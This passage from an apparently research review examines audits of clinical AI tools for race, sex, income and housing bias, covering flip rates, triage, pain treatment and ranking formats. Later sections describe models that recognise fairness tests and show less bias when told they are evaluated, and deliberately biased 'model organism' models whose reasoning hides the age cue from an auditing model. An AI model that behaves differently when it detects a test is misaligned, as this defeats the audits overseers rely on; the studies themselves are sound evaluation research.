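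The list reflects its authors' judgement, and others might write a different one. No clinician has approved it. Pfohl and colleagues asked raters whether the ideal answers to two matched questions should differ, and health equity experts said yes more often than physicians did. When raters thought the ideal answer was the same for both questions, they reported more bias if Med-PaLM 2's answers differed. When they thought the ideal answers should differ, the amount of bias they reported had no clear relationship to how similar the answers were. Even when a difference is justified, the tool's answers may differ in the wrong way.

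### Counting differences inside the acceptable range

Many cases have more than one defensible answer. For the chest-pain note, clinicians might accept level 2 or level 3. To separate sensitivity to identity from clinical error, Bellibatlu and colleagues propose a within-range flip rate, which counts only pairs in which both answers fall within the acceptable range.

Here is an invented result for 100 matched pairs:

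| Answers to the two versions | Pairs | Pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both inside the range | 80 | 12 |
| One inside, one outside | 15 | 15 |
| Both outside the range | 5 | 1 |

The ordinary flip rate is 28% (28/100), and the within-range rate is 15% (12/80). The 12 differences inside the range can still be unfair. Either level 2 or level 3 is defensible for one patient with chest pain, but a tool that regularly gives level 2 to White patients and level 3 to Black patients makes Black patients wait longer. Checking each answer for clinical errors would miss this pattern.

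The within-range rate leaves out the most serious cases, though. Suppose the Black patient received the unacceptable answer in 13 of the 15 pairs that had one. The tool would be making many more errors for Black patients, and the 15% rate would not show it. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, and their software also calculates measures that include every pair. An auditor should at least count the unacceptable answers for each group.

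The rate also depends on where the range comes from. Bellibatlu and colleagues take their ranges from published clinical rules, which may contain the inequalities that the audit is meant to find. A tool that undertreated everyone equally could stay inside such a range and score zero. The team has not calculated the rate for any model, because the ranges still need review by independent clinicians. So far one geriatrician has looked at four drafts, two of them outside her specialty.

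### Strict invariance or justified difference

Supporters of strict invariance want the tool to give the same answer for every version of a case. They can accept that groups differ and still argue that exceptions are too easy to abuse. Kidney specialists used race adjustments based on published data for about two decades, and a prevalence taken from medical records may reflect missed diagnoses. On this view, a tool that relies on race should instead use the fact that race stands in for. A better measurement, such as a blood test for heart damage, a test for sickle cell disease, or a question about where the patient will sleep tonight, can often replace the identifier.

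The argument for allowing some differences is that fairness means giving each patient suitable care, which may differ between patients. A tool could pass an invariance test by judging every patient as if she were a typical man, and still miss heart attacks in women. Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognise when group differences matter. Half require distinguishing between groups and half require treating them alike, so a model can't do well by always or never distinguishing. They found that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising relevant differences.

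Medical audits could borrow this design by including cases in which the identifier should change the answer. But a wrong answer to such a case might show only that the model doesn't know the medical fact. For this reason, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) left out Wang and colleagues' fact-based questions and used only those that depend on values.

The choice between the two views should depend on the decision the tool is making. Invariance is a sound default for race when the tool sets urgency or pain relief, because symptoms and test results are usually more informative than race, and known inequalities in human care mostly disadvantage Black patients. It is a poor standard for sex in diagnosing heart disease, or for housing in discharge planning, because it would count good care as bias. An auditor who departs from invariance should specify the decision, the expected direction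 of the difference and the clinical evidence for it before running the test. Evidence can show whether a woman's risk is lower, but a hospital still has to decide how many missed heart attacks it will accept to avoid unnecessary referrals.

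## What audits of clinical decision tools have found

Published audits of clinical decision tools seem to contradict each other, in large part because they tested different decisions and changed different details about the patient. The largest, from 2025, found that nine language models changed their recommendations according to the patient's race, housing, income and sexuality. A large November 2026 audit of pain treatment found almost no difference by race or sex.

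### The first audits of language models

Q-Pain (2021) tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 on its clinical cases and found that both models treated some combinations of race and gender differently. Neither model had been trained to follow instructions, as later models are, so the result shows that a model can pick up such differences from text, but not that current models still have them.

*Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases* (Zack, Lehman and colleagues, 2024), the best-known early test of GPT-4 for bias, examined its use in medical education, diagnosis, care plans and judgements about patients. In their review of this literature, Young and Matthews report that GPT-4 wrote stereotyped patient cases that did not reflect the variety of people who have a given condition. This is a problem for teaching materials, but it is weaker evidence of bias in clinical advice, because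 a model that always invents a patient of one race for a disease might still give the same advice for patients of different races who have it.

Other early studies examined predictions. In a study by Yang and colleagues, described in a systematic review by Omar and colleagues, GPT-3.5 predicted a death rate of 56.5% for White patients and 62.3% for Black patients. It also predicted higher costs and longer hospital stays for White patients. Such predictions may reproduce inequalities in real care, but predicting what will happen to a patient is different from recommending what should happen.

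### The 2025 emergency audit

*Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, published by Omar, Soffer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, is the largest matched-case audit and is separate from the systematic review. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. They asked about urgency, testing, treatment and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment.

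According to the summary in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the case described the patient as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ (lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or another sexual or gender minority). They recommended advanced imaging significantly more often for high-income patients than for low- or middle-income patients. All nine models showed these patterns, which remained after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported them.

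The same summary gives a six- to sevenfold excess of mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients. This ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since it could describe a difference between 1% and 7% or between 14% and 98%.

*Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of a smaller version of the audit, gives more detail about individual models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the 500 emergency cases. Two physicians reviewed 200 of them, and fewer than 5% of those needed changes. Each case had 23 versions with an identity and a control version without one. Nine models, including GPT-4o, answered four questions once for each version, giving 432,000 responses.

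The largest differences by far were in recommendations for mental health assessment. For GPT-4o, the preprint reports a 73% increase for homeless patients over the control, which probably understates the difference. It also reports a score difference of 0.84, and the two numbers are consistent only if "no" was scored as 1 and "yes" as 2. With that scoring, GPT-4o recommended an assessment for about 15% of control patients and 99% of homeless patients. The exact rates are uncertain because the preprint's figures for transgender men imply a different control rate for the same model.

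The differences in triage were much smaller. Only two of the nine models showed a significant difference in urgency. Llama-3.1-70B rated Black and Native American patients urgent about 5 percentage points more often than the control (P = 0.035), and Gemma-2-9B did the same for homeless patients. Across all nine models, the increase for Black, homeless, Native American and transgender patients was 1.5 to 1.8 points.

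These triage results are weak evidence. The preprint counts any p-value below 0.05 as significant without correcting for hundreds of comparisons. Its tests also treat the matched versions of a case as unrelated samples, which makes real effects harder to detect. Every comparison is with a patient who has no stated identity, so a higher rate for Black patients does not by itself show a gap between Black and White patients.

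The mental health results are harder to attribute to instability, because instability makes a model's answers vary in both directions and could not produce such a large rise for one group. Some homeless patients in an emergency department do need a mental health assessment, but a model that recommends one for nearly all of them is responding to the label "homeless" rather than the clinical details.

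### Exam questions with an added patient description

*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026) reports a high flip rate, but much of it may be unrelated to race or gender. The study gave six models 150 questions from American medical licensing exams, first as written and then with each of six openings added, such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with". The openings covered White, Black and Hispanic men and women. Of the 5,400 answers to questions with an opening, 1,097 (20.3%) differed from the same model's answer to the question without one.

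That figure includes the openings that describe White men and women, so it measures the effect of adding any description, not a difference between groups. The openings also contradict some of the questions. The software used 45 as the patient's age when it didn't recognise one in the question, so one question described the same patient as both a 45-year-old White man and a 25-year-old woman. On that question, MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, changed its answer for four of the six identities, including the White man.

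Randomness may account for more of the changes. Purkayastha and colleagues ran each question ten times at a temperature of 0.7 but do not report how often the answer changed between identical runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues found instability floors of up to 23.7% in other models, so a change rate of 20.3% could occur even if the descriptions had no effect.

The rates for individual models raise another problem, because they average 36% while the overall rate is 20.3%. The two figures should match, since each model contributed the same number of comparisons. The individual rates, which run from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM 8B, may be the share of questions on which at least one opening changed the answer.

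Purkayastha and colleagues also used software to classify the direction of MedGemma's changes. Of the 68 changes that could be classified, 47 were towards more aggressive care. GPT-4o mini produced the study's 3,128 reports of stereotyped reasoning. No clinician checked the classifications or the reports. The study is useful for finding questions that a clinician should review, but its 20.3% should not be quoted as a rate of demographic bias.

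Audits that use exam questions can reveal more by checking whether the answers are right. FairMedQA allows this check with 4,806 matched question pairs built from 801 cases. Young and Matthews report that its creators tested twelve models and found accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups. Unlike a flip rate, an accuracy gap shows that one group's version of the questions leads to more mistakes.

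### Triage of children

Aljohani and colleagues checked ten open models for consistency before starting their October 2026 audit of children's triage. They ran each model five times on the same 352 cases, with settings meant to remove random choice. Seven models gave identical answers every time, and two were nearly as consistent. They excluded the tenth, a small version of MedGemma, because its answers matched in only 28% of comparisons.

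The other nine models still differed widely in how much an added line about race or language changed their answers. The version of Qwen2.5-7B that Aljohani and colleagues had trained for triage changed its triage level in 4.6% of comparisons. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT changed its level in 72%, and in 55% it moved by more than one level on the five-level scale. Neither larger size nor medical training reliably made a model's answers more consistent.

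A change of two levels could seriously affect a child's care, whatever caused it. But these rates, like those from the exam questions, include the effect of adding any line at all. Comparing the groups with each other gives a clearer picture, as these results for the untrained Qwen2.5-7B show:

| Added line | Less urgent | More urgent | Net share less urgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 1.7% |
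| Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.0% |
| High-income neighbourhood | 14.5% | 1.7% | 12.8% |
| Low-income area | 3.1% | 8.5% | −5.4% |

The net effects of "Black" and "White" differ by one child out of 352. The gap between the two income descriptions is about 18 percentage points, and the child from the richer neighbourhood tends to wait longer.

Even the specially trained model responded to details that should not matter. Adding a line about a busy night or weekend shift made it choose a less urgent level in 10.5% of cases. Crowding may force everyone to wait, but it does not change how urgent a patient's condition is.

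### Two audits of pain treatment

The strongest evidence of unequal care by humans is in pain treatment, yet two audits found little sign of such inequality in language models. The first, *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations for pain management* (Young, Enichen and colleagues, 2025; a different research group from Young and Matthews), used 40 real cases of abdominal, back, head and musculoskeletal pain from a public database of hospital records. The researchers wrote a version of each case for every combination of race or ethnicity and sex, then tested GPT-4 and Gemini on all 480 versions.

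Neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or the opioid recommendations. The two models differed in how severe they judged the pain to be and how often they recommended a strong opioid. The null result for race and sex is hard to interpret because, as Young and Matthews point out, the study did not measure how often the models changed their answers to identical cases or establish how small a difference it could have detected.

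Young and Matthews tried to improve on both counts. Their main study collected 58,080 responses from 24 configurations of 17 models. The models ranged in size from Llama 3.2, which can run on a single workstation, to open models with hundreds of billions of parameters, and included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All 24 configurations assessed six cases Young and Matthews had written, and 17 of the configurations also assessed the 50 Q-Pain cases.

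They compared each of the other seven identities with a White man, which gave 1,386 comparisons across all cases, cues and outcomes. Only 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after correction across the whole study. Six remained significant under the less strict correction within a single configuration, all on the Q-Pain cases with explicit labels. In four of these, a model rated a Black patient's pain 0.15 to 0.17 points higher than the White man's on the 10-point scale. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men and Black women about 10 percentage points more often than to White men.

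When race was stated explicitly, Black patients got higher average pain ratings than White patients in 15 of the 17 configurations that assessed the Q-Pain cases, though the median gap was only 0.03 points. When names signaled race instead, Black patients got higher ratings in 12 of 17, with a median gap of 0.02 points. Extra care when race is stated may explain this pattern, but Young and Matthews did not test this.

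#### How much difference the pain audit rules out

The results for pain ratings are much more certain than those for opioids. Equivalence tests placed all 574 differences in pain ratings within one point of zero. That margin is wide, since it is half the change that patients with chronic pain consider important, but on the Q-Pain cases 237 of 238 differences were also within a quarter of a point.

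For the decision to offer an opioid, the tests showed that 229 of 238 differences were within 10 percentage points, but only 170 were within 5. The smallest margin that covered every difference was 16 points. For the high dose, the tests showed that 222 of 238 differences were within 10 points and 118 were within 5. In the first part of their study, Young and Matthews could not rule out gaps of about 20 points on the six cases they wrote themselves. A hospital would want to know about even a 5-point gap in who gets pain relief, and the audit cannot rule one out for many configurations.

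The result for pain ratings is firm but limited, because the clinical details of the Q-Pain cases explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each model's ratings, which left little room for the patient's identity to matter. Llama 3.2 gave each of the six original cases a single rating, whoever the patient was, so its perfect score for equal treatment may reflect a crude way of rating pain.

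#### A pattern that came from one name

When names were the only cue in the audit, Gemma 3 12B rated the White man's pain slightly lower than that of each of the seven other identities. The largest gap was 0.12 points, for Hispanic women, with a p-value of 0.015 before correction and 0.103 after it. This apparent pattern came from Greg Baker, one of the two names used for the White man.

Baker's average was 7.67, while the other fifteen names averaged between 7.73 and 7.83. Todd Walsh, the second White man, was in the middle of that range, and Emily Walsh, a White woman, shared the highest average. The other identities were rated higher than Baker in 13.3% of pairs and never lower. They were rated higher than Todd Walsh in 3.8% of pairs and lower in 2.9%.

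An auditor whose only White male name was Greg Baker might have reported that the model gives more weight to minority patients' pain than to White men's. Young and Matthews did not formally test the differences between names, and each average rests on 30 responses, so Baker's low score could be due to chance. Either way, White men's names did not consistently score low.

#### Differences between models

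The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. The table compares the largest gap between any identity and the White man with the range of results that different configurations gave for the White man himself, using the Q-Pain cases:

| Outcome | Largest gap between identities in any configuration | White man, lowest to highest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.17 points | 7.5 to 8.3 points |
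| Opioid offered | 10 percentage points | 74% to 100% |
| High dose recommended | 10 percentage points | 6% to 93% |

For the same patients, Gemma 3 almost never recommended the high dose and Llama 3.2 nearly always did. Recommendations also varied with how a model was run. When Young and Matthews raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss 120B, an open model from OpenAI, it recommended the high dose 16 to 19 percentage points less often. A copy of Gemma 3 run through an online service recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, though the two rated pain almost the same. The copies also used different serving software and prompt formats, so compression may not explain the difference.

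These differences affect patients of every race, so they are not demographic bias. But a hospital that tests one copy of a model and installs another has not tested the tool it will use on patients.

### ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a product that the public can use directly, in January 2026, days after its release. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions, one with test results and examination findings and one without. They gave ChatGPT Health each of these 60 cases in 16 forms, which varied the patient's race, gender and access to care, and whether the message included an anchoring statement, a remark that could falsely reassure or alarm. Each form of each case ran once, which gave 960 responses.

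The main finding is that the tool recognised only 48% of emergencies across all patients. The table gives the results by race, gender and access. The first pair of columns covers 14 cases in which the patient needed to see a doctor within two days or go to an emergency department. The second pair covers 30 borderline cases for which physicians accepted two levels, and counts shifts in either direction.

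| Comparison | Urgent cases rated too low | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Borderline cases with a shifted level | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black or race not stated | 17.0% and 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 7.1% and 9.6% | 0.61 (0.27 to 1.36) |
| Woman or man | 17.0% and 14.3% | 1.96 (0.51 to 7.53) | 9.2% and 7.5% | 1.38 (0.63 to 3.06) |
| Barrier to care or none | 14.3% and 17.0% | 0.51 (0.13 to 1.95) | 9.6% and 7.1% | 1.63 (0.73 to 3.64) |

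None of these differences is statistically significant. But anchoring statements raised the share of borderline cases whose level shifted from 3.3% to 13.3%, an odds ratio of 11.7 (3.7 to 36.6). The experiment could therefore detect a very large effect in borderline cases, and race, gender and access to care had no effect that large.

The odds ratio of 1.96 for race could mislead readers in the same way as the one from the 1999 catheterisation study, by suggesting that ChatGPT Health was about twice as likely to give too low a level for a Black patient. The level was too low in 19 of 112 responses about Black patients and 16 of 112 about patients with no stated race, a ratio of about 1.2. The published ratio is further from 1 because the statistical model allows for differences between cases.

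The intervals are wide because so few cases could show a difference. The tool underrated the case in 35 responses, and 28 of these were among the 32 responses to a single scenario about a severe asthma attack. With so many errors already, changing the patient's identity could hardly make that result worse. Most of the other urgent cases had almost no errors, so an effect of identity was unlikely to show there either. One reviewer also objected that the 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations never affect the output.

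In their reply to the reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that the race result does not rule out a clinically important disadvantage for Black patients, and that its wide interval reflects "sparse events rather than demonstrated equity". A revised discussion in the same file nevertheless describes the tool as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases", which the intervals do not support.

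The prompts stated race only for Black patients, as in "I'm a 55-year-old Black man", and did not mention it for White patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues note in their supplement that this was deliberate. It resembles how many people write, but it means the comparison combines the effect of being Black with the effect of mentioning race at all.

### Why the audits disagree

The type of decision probably explains most of the conflict. Differences are largest for mental health assessments and smallest for pain ratings. A description of a patient guarding a broken leg contains a good deal of information about pain. If the same patient is homeless and the question is whether to order a mental health assessment, the case contains little relevant information except the patient's circumstances. A model that associates homelessness with mental illness can then base its answer on that association.

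The audits also tested different identifiers. Homelessness and LGBTQIA+ identities produced the most striking results in the emergency audit, but neither pain audit included them. In audits that tested both race and social circumstances, race often had less effect, as with the untrained Qwen2.5-7B in children's triage. A triage audit by Jarrett and colleagues, which used patients' actual outcomes, found harmful changes for homelessness but not for race.

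The results on race alone barely conflict. The preprint by Omar and colleagues found that, averaged over nine models, a Black patient was less than 2 percentage points more likely than the control to get an urgent rating. The pain audit could not rule out a gap that small in opioid decisions, and the ChatGPT Health test could have missed a much larger one. The small differences in the preprint and the pain audit were also in the same direction, towards more urgent care or higher pain ratings for Black patients.

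#### What the audits count

Some audits appear to find more bias because they report flip rates where others report signed differences. In the first part of the pain audit, the open model Ministral 3 14B changed its decision about a strong opioid in 18.9% of pairs when Young and Matthews changed both the patient's name and the random seed. It also changed its decision in 16.0% of pairs when only the seed differed, and none of its signed differences was significant. Reported alone, the 18.9% would look much like the 20.3% from the exam questions.

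In the main study, changing the patient's demographics changed the answer a median of 0.5 percentage points more often than rerunning the same prompt with a new seed. A meaningful effect can produce an excess this small, as the formula for the instability floor shows, so the equivalence tests are better evidence that the differences are small.

The results of the emergency audit, the exam study and the children's triage audit also include any effect of merely adding a description of the patient. Young and Matthews avoid this by comparing seven described patients with an eighth who is also described.

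#### Older and newer models

Young and Matthews suggest that newer training has removed the most direct forms of bias, at least in short tasks with simple answers. Earlier results partly support this, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed differences in pain treatment that later models did not. But the pain study that found no effect in GPT-4 and Gemini appeared online in September 2024, the same month in which Omar and colleagues collected the GPT-4o answers for their preprint. The two studies reached opposite main conclusions about models of roughly the same generation, which suggests that the task mattered more than the model's age.

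Separating the two explanations would require testing old and new models on the same cases and questions. Asking current models the mental health question from the emergency audit would be a good start, because the older models differed most on that question.

#### Which results get published

Studies that find bias may also be more likely to be published, as Omar and colleagues warned in their systematic review. Young and Matthews cite two broader reviews, of 38 and 92 studies, that describe bias as pervasive, but such counts exaggerate how common it is if null results stay unpublished. The studies that Omar and colleagues reviewed also use very different measures, such as accuracy scores and the share of generated images that show each group, so a count combines findings that have little in common.

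The studies are also not all independent. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), an audit of simulated clinic cases, shares three of its five authors with the emergency audit. But a team's expectations do not seem to determine its results. Five researchers from the emergency audit, including Omar, also worked on the ChatGPT Health test, which found no significant effect of race or gender. Selective publication is also a poor explanation for a difference as large as the one GPT-4o showed for homeless patients.

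#### The strongest current models

None of the audits described here included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models at the end of 2026. The pain audit came closest, but it tested older or cheaper models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The newest model it tested was Beam, an open model that Reflection AI released in October 2026. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini when Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it.

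These results are still useful because hospitals may well choose cheaper models, or open ones they can run on their own computers. But the results can't replace a test of the newest models, since even two copies of the same model often recommended different doses.

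## How the form of the test affects the verdict

The same model can give conflicting answers when an auditor changes the form of the question. *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict* (2026) describes a Qwen model that ranked a hand injury above an ear complaint in overall priority. When it had to choose which of the two patients to treat first, it picked the ear complaint in 199 of 200 runs. Audits of race and gender bias face the same problem, because some use ratings, some decisions and some rankings.

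### Rating, deciding and ranking

Suppose a triage tool gives each patient a hidden urgency score from 0 to 10, and the White man with chest pain gets 6.2 while the Black man gets 6.0. If the tool reports whole numbers, both men get a 6. If it escalates everyone above 5, it escalates both. But if it has to rank the two men, it puts the White man first every time. A language model may not have a hidden score like this, but the example shows how a small preference that is undetectable in rounded scores or escalation decisions can determine every ranking.

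Yes-or-no decisions reveal little about bias when nearly every patient gets the same answer. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented hiring, lending and triage profiles that differed only in the person's name. Its main model, Claude Haiku, escalated only 18.8% of the borderline triage cases, which left little room for bias to lower any group's rate. The clinician who reviewed the cases also objected that triage assigns priority rather than turning patients away. A rating suits a tool that assesses each patient on arrival, while a ranking suits one that decides which of four waiting patients gets the next bed.

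Differences in sensitivity can explain why one format shows a gap and another doesn't, but not why a gap would change direction. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) reported such a reversal in charitable aid. Fourteen models judged requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, with names signalling race. When the models rated requests one at a time on a five-point scale, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants and Asian claimants 0.05 points higher. When the same models ranked requests side by side, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind White claimants, and there was no clear difference for Black claimants. These effects are tiny, but an auditor would have reported favouritism towards Asian claimants from the ratings alone and discrimination against them from the rankings alone.

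### The same question in hiring, lending and triage

In September 2026 Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 of Morla and colleagues' profiles in each field and gave each profile 40 different names, which were the only cue to race and gender. Five models (Qwen3.5, Kimi K3, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro) answered 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests. The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, and ranked profiles in lists of four, with ties allowed.

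The researchers hid the purpose of the main ranking test. Each list contained four profiles of different quality, and the researchers balanced the lists so that every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single list looked like a test of race, but the researchers could still calculate the effect of race across all of them.

The reversal did not appear. The 36 planned contrasts, none of which was significant after correction, covered three fields, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female). Their precision varies greatly, though:

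| Field | Rating, Black minus White (95% interval) | Smallest ranking gap the test could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | +0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | 0.074 places, after extra data |
| Lending | +0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | 0.132 places |
| Triage | +0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | 0.232 places |

The triage ratings are strong evidence that these names had almost no average effect on these 12 cases. The triage rankings are much less informative. If a tool placed Black patients one position further behind White patients in one list out of five, the average gap would be 0.2 places. This test could easily have missed a gap of that size, which is three times the penalty Lukk reported for Asian claimants.

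The choice of main test also limits what the study can show about Lukk's result. Vohra and Ravikiran made Black applicants in hiring their main test, although Lukk had found a ranking penalty for Asian claimants and none for Black claimants. They tested the other groups only as secondary comparisons. When they gave Lukk's aid requests to their own five models, both original effects were in the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. They suggest that something in the aid requests may produce the reversal, or that forcing models to rank equal cases in a strict order may produce part of it. They also did not measure whether the five models linked the names to race.

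### The effect of being listed first

The largest effect Vohra and Ravikiran measured in the rankings came from the order of the list. The profile listed first gained 0.11 places on average (95% interval 0.03 to 0.18), whoever it described. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, but the data are not enough to establish that position matters more.

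An auditor who always listed the White patient first would therefore have found a "racial" gap larger than the one Lukk reported, even in a model that ignored race. Balancing the order prevents this. Auditors can also show each pair in both orders and check whether the choice stays the same. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) did this in 27 sets of comparisons in which models chose between two texts. The share of choices that depended on the order ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

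Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that models chose options nearer the top of the list as the number of options grew, even though the right answers were spread evenly. But in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), three models mostly kept choosing the same advice when the lettered answers to triage questions were shuffled.

In *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, Gillani and Baig (2026) asked seven models to recommend one of five invented family doctors. Being listed first helped a doctor as much as charging $11 less per visit. Having a name that suggested a woman or a member of an ethnic minority helped as much as charging $7 to $14 less. The models mentioned gender or ethnicity in no more than 0.03% of their stated reasons, so anyone who read only those reasons would have missed the effect of the names.

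Balancing the order in which patients are listed makes an audit fair, but it doesn't remove the position effect from the tool. If a hospital's software lists patients alphabetically, people with surnames late in the alphabet could be disadvantaged every time, and surnames are related to ethnicity. An auditor should therefore also test the order the hospital uses.

### When models recognise the test

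A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran investigated this by showing each model one of its own earlier requests in a new session and asking what the request was for. They asked some models in an open question and also used a multiple-choice version that included "a test of fairness or demographic bias" among the options. They did this for four kinds of list:

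| Profiles in the list | Names or details | Called a fairness test, open question | Called a fairness test, multiple choice | Lists tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Names suggest different races | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Identical | Same group, different hobby or neighbourhood | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| Different quality | Names suggest different races | 2% | 70% | 0% |
| Different quality | Names all from the same group | 5% | 74% | 0% |

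The multiple-choice figures are inflated, because the models chose the fairness option for 74% of lists that contained no racial comparison. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *EvalDetectBench*, where questions that drew out one model's awareness of being tested worked little better than chance on others. The open question gives a more conservative estimate, but it captures only what a model states. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it examined differed between test prompts and ordinary ones, so a model may register a test without mentioning it.

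#### Why the ties carry no information

The instructions allowed equal ranks for cases of equal priority, and the four cases were identical, so the ties in the first row were correct answers. They are not evidence of fairness or of concealed bias. An unbiased model would tie the cases, but so would a model that ranks Black patients lower whenever cases differ, as long as it detects that these are identical.

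The lists that differed only in a hobby show that the ties are not a special response to race. This weakens Lukk's suggestion that models split money equally between people of different races because they recognise an obvious test. Lukk asked models to divide $10,000 between requests from people of different races. When the requests were otherwise identical, the typical model split the money equally every time. When the requests also differed in their circumstances, equal splits fell to 2% and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. As evidence that the models had recognised the test, Lukk noted that they rarely split the money equally when the requests differed in the cause of the person's need. But the cause of need, unlike a hobby, is a reason to treat people differently. Lukk also acknowledged that equal treatment might be the right response to equal requests.

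Recognising a test can still affect a model's behaviour. When *Value Leakage* (2026) added a sentence to a donation task telling models that the prompt was part of an evaluation, measured bias fell for almost all of them. That experiment did not involve patients. Vohra and Ravikiran could not separate the effect of recognition from the effect of identical cases, because the two always occurred together.

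Most of the audits of clinical tools avoid the obvious form of this problem because they send each version of a case in a separate conversation. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models openly about a single profile, no model described it as a fairness test. Auditors who want to test rankings should use lists of clinically different patients, as the disguised test did, although they will need many more lists to get a precise answer.

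### Planting a disparity of known size

Besides calculating the smallest effect that an audit could detect, an auditor can plant a disparity of known size in the data and see whether the analysis recovers it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their disguised triage rankings:

| Planted disparity | Recovered disparity (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.12 to 0.17) |
| 0.10 | 0.08 (−0.07 to 0.22) |
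| 0.25 | 0.19 (0.14 to 0.25) |
| 0.50 | 0.48 (0.33 to 0.62) |

The estimates follow the planted sizes, so the calculation works. The audit would have detected the planted difference of 0.50, but the interval for 0.10 includes zero, so it would have reported no significant difference there. The effects in dispute, such as Lukk's 0.067, are in the range where the test is unreliable.

The size of the planted bias therefore matters. Morla and colleagues replaced the language model with a simple program that took 25 points off the score of anyone with a Black woman's name, and their software detected the penalty. The real gaps they later found in hiring were between 1.4 and 2.7 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting a 25-point penalty shows that the software isn't broken, but is weak evidence that it can detect gaps of only a few points.

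An auditor should also run the analysis on data with no disparity, to check that it doesn't find one. In an early draft, Morla and colleagues compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the gap between two identical runs. The gap between groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as evidence of substantial bias. But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers. With normally distributed noise, the ratio is 2.25 on average even when the groups don't differ, so chance explained nearly the whole result.

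Planting a disparity in the results can't reveal every mistake. In a side test, Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their hiring instructions, and one wording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to the original. But their schedule had accidentally paired Black names with weaker applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points once they compared names on the same applications. A planted disparity also can't show whether the model detected the names, because testing that requires a biased model.

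### Models trained with a known bias

In October 2026 Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, described how they built such models. They trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B to follow one of three rules when answering medical exam questions:

- If the patient is a woman, choose rheumatoid arthritis.
- If the patient is young, choose aggressive treatment.
- If the patient is Asian, choose a low dose.

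The researchers kept 163 versions that had learned their rule well. For the age and race rules, a version had to choose the biased answer in at least 60% of cases with the relevant patient and no more than 30% of cases without. For the gender rule, the thresholds were at least 75% and no more than 5%.

Another language model then acted as the auditor. It was told only that the model it was examining might be biased. It started with ten of that model's answers and could write new cases to test its hypotheses. A third model scored the auditor's conclusion against the true rule. The auditor did best on race and worst on age.

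The difference closely followed how often the biased models cited each attribute in their reasoning. When they chose the biased answer, they cited the patient's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. In one audit of an age-biased model, the auditor also used a tool that alters a model's internal activity to make it more honest. The altered model mentioned lithium, which was not in the case. The auditor then looked for a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and never tested the patient's age.

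A matched-case audit that varied age would have exposed a gap of roughly 30 percentage points or more in these models, regardless of what appeared in their reasoning. But the auditor would have needed to think of testing age first. Auditors can use an open-ended search to look for identifiers to test, then use matched cases to measure their effect.

The experiment is a limited check on auditors because the trained biases are far larger than most differences in real audits. Because all 163 models were biased, the experiment also can't show how often the auditor would flag a fair model as biased. Training directly on the biased answers damaged the models' medical accuracy more than training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did. Among the race-biased models, the more accurate ones mentioned the bias more often. An auditor that succeeds on a damaged model may therefore not succeed on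 a tool that a hospital would use.

### From one configuration to another

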